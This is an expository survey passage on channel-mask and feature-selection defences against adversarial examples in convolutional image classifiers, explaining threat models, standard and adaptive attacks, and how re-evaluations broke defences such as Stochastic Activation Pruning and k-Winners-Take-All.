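# Channel masks and feature selection inside convolutional networks as defences against adversarial examples

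## What is a channel mask, and how is robustness measured?

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through layers, each of which responds to patterns in the previous layer's output. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network mislabels it. Some defences insert a module into the network that multiplies its internal signals by a set of numbers, called a mask, to shrink or delete the signals that the designers expect an attack to exploit. Researchers have proposed modules of this kind since 2018. Any defence looks good against a weak attack, so judging these modules is largely a matter of measuring robustness properly.

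### Channels and masks

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the filter's pattern is present. The last block of ResNet-18, a network used throughout this literature, outputs 512 channels.

The number that a unit outputs for a given image is its activation. For a whole channel, "activation" here means the average over the feature map, which the network obtains by global average pooling. For a channel c of height H and width W,

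GAP(z)_c = (1/HW) Σ_h Σ_w z_{c,h,w}

so a 2×2 map holding 0, 6, 4 and 2 has an activation of 3. ResNet-18 pools its last block in this way and feeds the averages to a linear layer. That layer multiplies each average by one weight per class and adds up the products to get a score, or logit, for every class. The highest logit gives the prediction.

A channel mask is a vector m of non-negative multipliers, one per channel, and applying it means computing

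z'_c = m_c · z_c

for every position in channel c's map. Take a toy network with three channels and two classes. Its weights are (1, 0.5, −0.5) for "cat" and (0.2, 0.2, 1) for "dog". An attacker alters a cat photo so that the third channel's activation rises from 1 to 3, and the defender applies the mask (1, 0.5, 0).

| Image | Channel activations | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
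| Clean cat photo | 2, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Attacked cat photo | 2, 1, 3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Attacked cat photo, masked | 2, 0.5, 0 | 2.25 | 0.5 |

The mask restores the right answer here because it is zero on the channel the attacker inflated. On a genuine dog photo with activations 0.5, 1 and 3, the same mask changes the logits to 0.75 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", so the network misclassifies an image that it would have classified correctly without the mask.

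### Four ways in which masks differ

A mask can be set during training and stay fixed for every image, or the module can compute a new one from each image. The dog photo shows why many designers prefer the second option. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) scores each channel for the current image and derives the multipliers from the scores. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pools the image's channels, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and turns the output into a mask.

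Masks can also be either deterministic or random. A random mask can multiply the channels by different values each time the same image passes through the network, so the gradients an attacker computes are noisy.

Masks can be hard, with multipliers of exactly 0 or 1, or soft, with values in between (and sometimes above 1). A soft mask can be nearly hard. If a module passes a channel's score s through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−αs)), the constant α controls how hard the mask is. With α = 1, scores of 0.3 and −0.3 give multipliers of 0.57 and 0.43. With α = 10, the value that Yan and colleagues use for their near-binary variant, the multipliers are 0.95 and 0.05. The module of Gonçalves and colleagues instead gets close to 0 or 1 with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which adds random noise to a score and then applies a steep but differentiable squashing function.

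A mask can hold one multiplier per channel or one per element of every feature map. For a layer with 512 channels and 4×4 maps, that means 512 or 8,192 multipliers. The per-element mask can remove a disturbance in one corner of a map without changing the rest.

Of these four choices, computing the mask from the input matters most for security, because an attacker who controls the input can then influence the mask as well as the features. The clean cat photo, for example, has activations 2, 1 and 1. If a perturbation left all three unchanged but lowered the first channel's multiplier to 0.2 and kept the other two at 1, the logits would be 0.4 for "cat" and 1.28 for "dog". The attack would succeed without inflating any feature, because the module would suppress the evidence for the right class. A real perturbation would usually change both the features and the mask.

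### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little unless we know what the attacker may do. Nearly all the work on channel masks uses the same rules. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change any number of them, each by at most ε = 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Formally, for an image x with correct class y, the attacker looks for an image x′ such that the L∞ distance between the two images, max_i |x′_i − x_i|, is at most 8/255 and the network's highest logit for x′ belongs to a class other than y.

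The attacker also knows the network completely, including its architecture and all its weights. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defend this "white-box" assumption as realistic because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute and attack that instead. The resulting images often fool the original network too.

A change of 3% per pixel can be enough to fool a network because the effects of many small changes add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear unit that has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output changes by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image, the usual test case, has 32×32 pixels in three colours, so n = 3,072. With ε = 0.03 and m = 0.01, one input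 contributes about 0.0003 and all of them together contribute almost 1.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. The definition includes the attack because a better attack may succeed where the last one failed. Carlini and Wagner point out that running attacks therefore yields only an upper bound on robustness.

### The standard attacks

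The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇_x L), where L is the classification loss. It needs little compute but is a fairly weak attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α and projects the image back into the permitted range after each repetition: x^{t+1} = Π(x^t + α·sign(∇_x L)). The number in names such as PGD-20 and PGD-100 is the number of steps.

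C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, replaces the usual loss with the margin −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i, which is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. For the toy cat photo, the margin is −0.4 before the attack and 2.6 after it.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses the network's output scores but not its gradients.

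AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so the robust accuracy it reports can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack. For one robust CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four individual attacks and 44.04% under the ensemble. The model's creators had reported 47.04%. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. For 13 models, the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

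### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence so far changes how the network learns. In adversarial training, one attacks the current network during training and fits the weights to the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD carries out approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the results. The worst case is essential. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on random noise of the same size, its error rate on FGSM examples stayed at 86% or above, whereas training on FGSM examples cut the error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

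Two variants of adversarial training recur in the experiments on masks, and both include clean images in the outer minimisation alongside the attacked ones. TRADES splits the error into mistakes on clean images and errors that arise when a perturbation pushes an image across the decision boundary, and lets the trainer trade one against the other. MART treats images differently if the network misclassifies them even before an attack.

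Adversarial training has a large effect on robust accuracy. Under PGD-20, Yan and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0% for a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 46.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most mask modules go into a backbone (the ordinary network that hosts the module) that is also adversarially trained, so a robust accuracy of 50% is very little evidence that the mask helps. To estimate the mask's contribution, one has to train the same backbone in the same way without the module and subtract its robust accuracy from that of the masked network. Even then, the difference could arise because the mask makes the network more robust or because the attack works less well against the masked network.

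### Why ignoring some features might help

The reasoning behind the whole family draws on Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

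E[ inf_{δ∈S} y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is a non-robust feature. It helps the network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can manipulate it to cause a misclassification. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones.

To show that non-robust features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person; a frog might be labelled "truck". A new network trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set, compared with 95.3% for normal training data and 10% for guessing. In a second version, they chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that the visible content of each image consistently indicated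 the wrong class, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The networks had therefore learned enough from the perturbations to classify unperturbed images.

On this view, adversarial training works by stopping the network from relying on non-robust features, and a mask is meant to do something similar inside the network. Ilyas and colleagues define a deep network's features as the activations of its penultimate layer. In ResNet-18 these are the pooled channels, so a mask on that layer multiplies the features directly. If some channels carry mostly non-robust features, a network that doesn't use those channels should be harder to fool.

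*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. A mask that deletes a channel carrying such a feature also removes real evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

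Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) find in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some adversarial examples exploit no feature of the data. They trained several copies of a network from different random starts and checked whether an image that fools one copy also shifts the predictions of the others. If it does not, they call the image an adversarial bug, because it exploits a flaw specific to one set of weights. Against normally trained networks, bugs make up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small perturbation sizes. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, perturbations had to reach about 32/255, four times the usual limit of 8/255, before they substantially manipulated predictive features. Researchers test masks at the usual limit, so part of what a mask suppresses may not be a non-robust feature in the 2019 sense.

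Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. Ordinary training on the cleaned images gave 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the cleaned images still contained non-robust features.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

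FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss to find adversarial examples. A defence can therefore score well against them by making that gradient less useful, even if just as many adversarial examples exist. This is called gradient masking (unrelated to channel masks), and it makes measured robustness higher than real robustness.

It can arise from something as innocent as the scale of the logits. Multiply all of them by 1,000 and every prediction stays the same, but the probability p_y that the network assigns to the correct class moves to almost exactly 1. The gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss is

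(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

and with p_y ≈ 1 and every other p_i ≈ 0 it vanishes, so PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Their cross-entropy version of PGD left it with 79.67% accuracy, and the full AutoAttack ensemble left 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make plain PGD effective again.

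Masks can also make gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples. A hard mask that keeps only the k largest activations multiplies each activation by 0 or 1. These multipliers change in jumps and have zero slope between jumps, so the gradient doesn't show how to change the input to flip one. A random mask gives a different gradient on every pass, even for the same input.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Against a random mask, the attacker can average the gradient over many passes; AutoAttack's version for randomised defences uses 20. Against a hard mask, the attacker can compute gradients through a smooth approximation. If the mask depends on the input, the attacker can add a loss term that pushes the multipliers in a harmful direction. The standard AutoAttack has no such term because it uses the same settings for every network, and Croce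 and Hein recommend it as a "minimal test" for new defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench covers more than 120 models and accounts for this limitation by listing the best known robust accuracy for each model next to the AutoAttack figure. By 2022, adaptive attacks had already broken several early defences that dropped activations.

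## What became of the first defences that dropped activations?

Between 2018 and 2020, three groups proposed defending convolutional networks by setting many activations to zero. Stochastic Activation Pruning drops activations at random on every pass, Random Mask deletes a random set before training, and k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest. All three methods mask individual activations rather than whole channels. Each group reported higher robustness without adversarial training. Stronger attacks later cut the robust accuracy of Stochastic Activation Pruning and k-Winners-Take-All to almost zero, and Random Mask did badly in its designers' own white-box test.

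### Stochastic Activation Pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, describe a mask that one can add to a finished network without retraining it. For a layer with activations h_1, …, h_m, Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) computes

p_j = |h_j| / Σ_k |h_k|

and then draws r activations with these probabilities, putting each one back after the draw. An activation survives if at least one draw picks it, which happens with probability

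q_j = 1 − (1 − p_j)^r.

SAP divides every survivor by q_j and sets the rest to zero. Averaged over many passes, each activation therefore keeps its original value. In the main version r equals m, the number of activations in the layer. With four activations and four draws, the numbers look like this:

| Activation | Chance of survival | Value if it survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 97% | 6.16 |
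| 3 | 76% | 3.95 |
| 0.9 | 31% | 2.86 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 2.54 |

The network's final output is the average of several such passes. The argument for randomness comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who knows your strategy, the best strategy is generally a random one.

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on a ResNet-20 trained normally on CIFAR-10. Their strongest attack moved each pixel by 1/255 per step and took as many steps as the perturbation limit allowed, such as four steps for a limit of 4/255. At each step it averaged the gradient over 10 random passes. They also attacked the undefended network in the same way and tested the SAP network on the resulting images.

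| Limit | Undefended network | SAP, attack computed on SAP | SAP, attack computed on undefended network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The claim rests on the third column, where SAP keeps 76.7% accuracy at 4/255. The fourth column should have caused concern, because the attack on SAP did 26 percentage points worse than the attack on the undefended network. An attacker who knows about SAP can always ignore it, so a well-designed attack should do at least as well on SAP as on the undefended network. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the gap to gradients through SAP being noisy and slow to compute. They estimated that averaging over 1,000 passes would take about six hours on eight GPUs for a batch of 512 images.

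### Averaging gradients over the randomness

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write that one sign of gradient masking is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. They examined nine defences accepted at the same conference as SAP and found that seven depended on making gradients useless. They broke six of these completely and the other partially.

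With a random defence, the gradient from a single pass is the true gradient plus noise. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and noise can easily flip a sign. Suppose the true gradient at one pixel is 0.2 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single pass gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 10 passes raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

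The technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If f_r is the network with random choices r, the attacker uses

∇_x E_r[f_r(x)] = E_r[∇_x f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ∇_x f_{r_i}(x).

A perturbation that works on average over SAP's random masks will also work against a prediction that averages over them, so the attacker doesn't need to know which activations SAP will drop.

Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 passes per step and ran many more steps than the original attack had. They reported 9% accuracy at a limit of 0.015 (about 4/255) and 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). They also tried a stricter test, in which an attack succeeded only if the network misclassified the image 10 times out of 10. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

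In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain that these figures rested on a mistake. Carlini had written the copy of SAP used in the 2018 attack and had not averaged its outputs over several passes. Without averaging, he had to double r to match SAP's clean accuracy of about 83%. An activation of average size then survives 86% of passes instead of 63%, so the network he attacked dropped far fewer activations than the original defence.

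The 2018 attack mostly failed against a correct copy of SAP, which averaged 100 passes. Even with more than 10,000 steps at a limit of 0.031, it pushed fewer than half of the images into a wrong class chosen in advance. Images computed on the undefended network reached the chosen class 70% of the time, so SAP again did worse against an attacker who ignored it.

Dhillon and Carlini then used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had introduced for layers without usable gradients. The attacker runs the real network forwards, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function with similar outputs had replaced the difficult layer. For SAP, they computed the gradient through the network with no activations dropped, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

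SAP's formula suggests why this worked when averaging did not. In the example above, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 become 2.86 and 2.54 if they survive. They differ mostly in how often they survive, but backpropagation through each pass treats the set of survivors as fixed. The gradient can therefore miss most of the effect of changing a small activation, however many passes the attacker averages. (The EOT identity above is exact only if the distribution of r doesn't depend on x, and in SAP it does.) The undefended network's gradient includes the full effect of small activations, and the network is a good stand-in because SAP preserves each activation on average.

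This would also fit a result that Dhillon and colleagues left unexplained in 2018. They tried ordinary dropout and several kinds of Gaussian noise in place of SAP, and none appeared nearly as robust. Dropout's survival probabilities don't depend on the image, so averaging gives the attacker the correct gradient.

BPDA follows a gradient that is technically wrong, and Dhillon and Carlini warn that using BPDA carelessly often weakens an attack.

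### Random Mask

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *RANDOM MASK*, use chance only once. Before training, they draw a binary pattern for each channel of a layer and apply

z'_{c,h,w} = m_{c,h,w} · z_{c,h,w}, with m_{c,h,w} ∈ {0, 1}.

The pattern deletes a fixed share of the positions in each feature map, called the drop ratio, and stays the same for every image in training and testing. An ordinary filter is applied at every position, so the network learns to detect whether a feature is present but learns little about where it is. Luo and colleagues hoped that filters with most positions missing would force the network to learn how features are arranged. An attack that adds part of a monkey's face to an image of a panda would then have less effect, because the added part is in the wrong place.

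Their main claims concern black-box transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial images on one network and tries them on another. Their ResNet-18, with a drop ratio of 0.85 and trained only on clean images, reached 90.30% under seven-step PGD at 8/255 computed on a normally trained network. They list 86.00% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and 7.56% for a ResNet-18 without a mask.

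A transfer attack works well only if the source and target networks are similar, and a mask that removes 85% of the positions makes them less similar. A smaller experiment by Luo and colleagues, using FGSM at 16/255, supports this reading. A network with a drop ratio of 0.7 kept 49.14% accuracy when the adversarial images came from an unmasked ResNet-18. Accuracy was 23.26% when the images came from a network with the same mask but different starting weights, and 23.54% when they came from one with a different random mask of the same ratio. An attacker could therefore roughly halve the remaining accuracy by training their own masked network, without knowing the defender's mask or weights.

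Even against transferred images, the benefit depended on masking single positions in early layers. Luo and colleagues compared several variants under 20-step PGD at 16/255, computed on a DenseNet-121:

| Variant of ResNet-18 | Accuracy under transferred PGD | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | 2.96% | 95.33% |
| 90% of positions removed, early layers | 83.08% | 87.68% |
| 90% of channels removed, early layers | 19.33% | 93.27% |
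| 70% of positions removed, deep layers | 3.24% | 94.61% |

Removing whole channels gave far less protection than removing the same share of positions, and masks in the deep layers gave almost no protection. This is evidence against removing channels at random, but not against masking deliberately chosen channels.

The white-box results are in an appendix. They are easy to interpret because a fixed mask only multiplies activations by constants. Gradients pass through it normally, so plain PGD doesn't need to average gradients or replace the mask with an approximation.

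| White-box attack | No mask | Drop ratio 0.5 | Drop ratio 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD at 2/255, 4 steps | 24.26% | 42.35% | 49.30% |
| PGD at 4/255, 6 steps | 3.40% | 9.11% | 19.88% |
| PGD at 8/255, 10 steps | 0.02% | 0.42% | 3.28% |

At the usual perturbation limit, the masked network keeps at most 3.28% accuracy. The appendix has no white-box figures for drop ratios above 0.7, which did best against transferred images. The gains at 2/255 and 4/255 may be real, since a fixed mask should not hide the gradient, but four or six attack steps are too few to confirm them.

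Luo and colleagues also noticed that adversarial images made against masked networks often look like the wrong class to people too, and they ask whether such images should count as adversarial. That's a fair question for their CIFAR-10 examples, which used perturbation limits of 16/255 and 32/255, but it doesn't explain the result at 8/255. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019), which describes a closely related design with masked positions, likewise bases its claim of state-of-the-art robustness on two transfer-based attacks.

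### k-Winners-Take-All

A standard network passes each layer's output through a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replace it with

φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise.

They treat all the feature maps of a layer as one long vector and keep a fixed share γ of its elements. For 512 channels of size 4×4 and γ = 0.1, they keep 819 of the 8,192 elements. In the previous section's terms, this is a hard, deterministic mask that depends on the image.

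The k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) function makes the network discontinuous. Suppose two units output 3.01 and 3.00, k is 1, and the next layer multiplies the outputs by 1 and −1 and adds the results. The sum is 3.01, because k-WTA keeps the larger output and sets the other to zero. If a tiny perturbation changes the outputs to 3.00 and 3.01, k-WTA keeps the second output instead, and the sum becomes −3.01. Without k-WTA, the sum would have moved from 0.01 to −0.01.

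Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the input vector almost certainly changes the set of winners. An attacker who follows the gradient would therefore encounter repeated jumps in the network's output. They argue that training still works because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image does. Their stated aim is to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". They also expect BPDA to fail because the attacker would need a smooth approximation for every layer, and the errors would add up.

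They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, using PGD, C&W, two other gradient attacks and adversarial images transferred from another network. Each claimed accuracy below is the lowest under any of these attacks.

| Training | ReLU | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 55.0% |

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, including k-WTA, and circumvented all of them. They noted that the original attacks on k-WTA had run for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck.

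### Estimating a gradient across jumps

To see why PGD was failing, Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest logit as the input moved in a random direction. The curve was a series of nearly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient gives only the slope of the stretch where the image lies and no information about the next jump, and PGD's steps are long enough to cross many jumps.

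An attacker can avoid this problem by measuring the trend in the network's loss over a wider region, which requires no gradients. For example, a staircase with steps 0.01 wide and 0.01 high has zero slope everywhere except at the jumps, where its slope is undefined. But comparing the heights 0.1 to the left and 0.1 to the right of a point gives a rise of 0.2 over a distance of 0.2, which is the correct overall slope of 1.

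Tramèr and colleagues started from this idea. The formula they give for their final attack averages gradients over random points around the image:

g(x) ∝ Σ_δ [∇_x L(f(x + δ), y) + ∇_x L(f(x − δ), y)]

where each δ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. The slope of any one stretch is largely an accident of which units won there. Over thousands of stretches the accidents tend to cancel, and what remains is the direction in which the loss rises across the neighbourhood. An average of gradients does leave out the jumps themselves, which the staircase comparison includes, so it can work only if the slopes on different stretches have a common tendency.

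An attack on the k-WTA networks used 20,000 noise samples per step for 100 steps, or about two million gradient computations per image. It reduced the normally trained network's accuracy from 13.1% to 0%. It reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.16%, compared with a claimed accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues give as 50.0%.

Xiao and colleagues had tested k-WTA for gradient masking by attacking it with images computed on an independently trained copy of the network. Images that worked better than white-box attacks would have been a sign of masking, but these worked less well, so they concluded that the sign was absent. Tramèr and colleagues reply that two copies of a network trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robustness or less.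 According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the test also left out black-box attackers who have the whole training set and can query the network. Such queries can reveal gradient masking, which is one reason to include a gradient-free attack in a standard test such as AutoAttack.

### Masks combined with adversarial training

The 0.16% result matters most for the defences that followed, because most of them also combine a mask with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no such mask, below 47% at the same limit. So k-WTA cancelled nearly all of the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

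Under the min-max objective, adversarial training fits the weights to the images that the training attack finds. If the mask makes that attack fail, the network never trains on the images that would fool it. Athalye and colleagues observed the same effect in 2018 with thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

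The evidence on SAP is weaker. Dhillon and colleagues added it to a network that had already had mild adversarial training, in which 20% of the images carried perturbations of 2/255. They reported gains of 7.8 percentage points at 16/255 and 7.9 at 32/255. They attacked the network using FGSM with gradients averaged over SAP's randomness, the approach that later proved unreliable against SAP alone. The gains therefore deserve little weight, even though neither the 2018 re-evaluation nor the erratum reports an attack on the combination. Luo and colleagues trained Random Mask on clean images only.

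The re-evaluations therefore refute the claims that SAP and k-WTA provide robustness on their own, and that k-WTA does so with adversarial training. They do not show that every mask trained jointly with adversarial training must fail. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke might still improve robustness, provided that testing with a strong adaptive attack confirms it. A mask is more likely to work if PGD can find real adversarial examples through it during training, which is why many later modules use differentiable masks.

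## How can a network score its own channels?

SAP and k-WTA select activations by size, so an activation that an attacker has inflated is likely to survive. Two defences from 2021, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) and Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), instead estimate which channels support the right class. Each attaches a small classifier, or probe, to an intermediate layer, uses it to score every channel for the current image, and multiplies each channel by a number that depends on its score. Both modules are trained adversarially, together with the backbone, and both grew out of comparisons between channel activations on clean and attacked images.

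### What an attack does to channel activations

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, once normally and once adversarially. They recorded the 512 channel activations in the penultimate layer for clean test images and for PGD-20 versions of them. In the normally trained networks, the attacked images generally produced higher activations. Adversarial training narrowed this gap by lowering the activations on attacked images.

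They also counted how often each channel was active, which they defined as exceeding 1% of the highest activation among the 512 channels. For clean images of a single class, a normally trained ResNet-18 used some channels very often and others rarely. Attacked images activated the rarely used channels more often and the frequently used ones less often. After adversarial training, clean and attacked images used channels with similar frequency, but attacked images still activated many of the rarely used ones (roughly channels 350 to 500 in order of frequency). The general pattern was the same with thresholds of 0.5% and 5%, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In an adversarially trained ResNet-152, an attack on 5,900 ImageNet pictures of dogs also made channels active more often.

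Adversarial training therefore corrects the size of the activations but only partly corrects their spread across channels. Bai and colleagues call the rarely used channels redundant and non-robust, but how often a channel is used can't establish either on its own. A channel that detects an unusual ear shape may respond to only a few cats and still be good evidence of a cat when it does.

Yan and colleagues sorted the channels by their weights for the true class in ResNet-18's final linear layer. These weights are the simplest case of what they call relevance, the gradient of a class score with respect to a channel's activation. Relevance is positive for channels that support the class and negative for those that count against it.

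In a normally trained ResNet-18, clean images mostly activated channels that supported their class, while attacks amplified the channels that opposed it. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) adds that attacks also weaken the supporting channels. Adversarial training made channel activations on clean and attacked images much more similar. However, around 150 of the channels with the lowest weights for the true class were still far more active on attacked images, which lowers that class's logit.

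The adversarially trained network was also much more robust for some classes than for others. Under PGD-20, it correctly classified 69.0% of automobiles but only 16.7% of cats, compared with 46.6% across all ten classes. For automobiles, the channels with the largest weights were usually also the most active. For cats, the most active channels ranked between 26th and 125th by weight, so they only moderately supported the label "cat".

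Yan and colleagues hypothesised from this that suppressing channels with negative relevance should make a network more robust, and that scaling the remaining channels according to their relevance should too.

### Do the correlations show a cause?

Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. Leaving out constant terms, the gap between a wrong class j and the true class y is

z_j − z_y = Σ_c (w_{j,c} − w_{y,c}) · a_c

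where a_c is channel c's activation and w_{j,c} is its weight for class j. An attack succeeds when it makes this gap positive. To do so, it has to raise channels that favour j over y, lower channels that favour y over j, or both. In the toy network from the first section, the attack raised the third channel by 2. That channel's weights are 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for "cat", so the gap grew by 1.5 × 2 = 3, from −0.4 to 2.6.

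Every successful attack on a network with a linear final layer must leave some trace of this kind, whatever went wrong in the earlier layers. High activations on channels that oppose the true class may therefore be only a symptom of a successful attack. The difference between automobiles and cats is also hard to interpret, because cats look like dogs, and that resemblance could cause both the weak alignment between activations and weights and the low robust accuracy.

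For further evidence, Bai and colleagues compared how often channels were active in networks trained with CAS, SAP, k-WTA and Prototype Conformity Loss, a method that pulls the features of each class together. CAS suppressed rarely used channels the most. They argue that, within a network, robustness improves as channels' activation frequencies on attacked images get closer to those on clean images. But the four defences differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how often channels are active.

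Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, cite both CAS and CIFS among studies that measure how sensitive channels are to an attack, and argue that such measurements mainly show correlations. To find out which channels cause a failure, one has to intervene on them.

Their intervention starts with the activations h of a clean image and the activations h′ of its attacked version at the same layer. They choose a set of channels, replace those channels in h with the ones from h′ and run the rest of the network on the mixture:

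h^Φ = m · h + (1 − m) · h′

Here m is 0 for the channels in the chosen set Φ and 1 for all others. If the prediction changes, the attack's effect on those channels was enough to change it.

Coppola and Lee tried replacing all 560 combinations of three channels among the 16 in the first layer of a ResNet-20 trained normally on CIFAR-10. Most combinations had little effect, but the worst reduced accuracy by 98 percentage points on images the network had previously classified correctly. Replacing a single channel lowered it by at most 19 points. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, replacing some combinations of four channels out of 32 reduced accuracy by more than 50 points.

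These results came from images made with a version of PGD. With two other attacks, Coppola and Lee had to replace almost all 16 channels to do comparable damage. One reason is probably that both attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The resulting image lies only just across the decision boundary, so restoring a few clean channels is enough to recover the original label. Even so, the combinations that changed the logits most were very similar across the attacks.

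Some channels therefore cause far more damage than others when an attack corrupts them, which supports the basic idea behind channel masks. But the experiment differs from CAS and CIFS in two ways. It tests the first layer of normally trained networks, whereas these modules work best in the last layers of adversarially trained ones. It also inserts corrupted channels into clean images, whereas a mask has to remove them from attacked images. Removing them helps only if the remaining channels still contain enough evidence for the right class, so masking three channels may not correct a prediction even if corrupting those three was enough to break it.

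Coppola and Lee also found that the most damaging channels tended to have filters with large weights. Large weights amplify both the perturbation and the ordinary signal, so a mask that removes these channels may reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

### Channel-wise Activation Suppressing

CAS pools the output of a layer and feeds the channel activations to a linear probe, which works like ResNet-18's final layer. The probe makes its prediction ŷ using a weight matrix M with one column for each class.

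The module then uses one column of M as the mask. During training, it takes the column of the true label y. At test time nobody has the true label, so it takes the column of the probe's own prediction:

z'_c = M_{c,y} · z_c in training, and z'_c = M_{c,ŷ} · z_c at test time.

The later layers receive the masked channels and make the final prediction.

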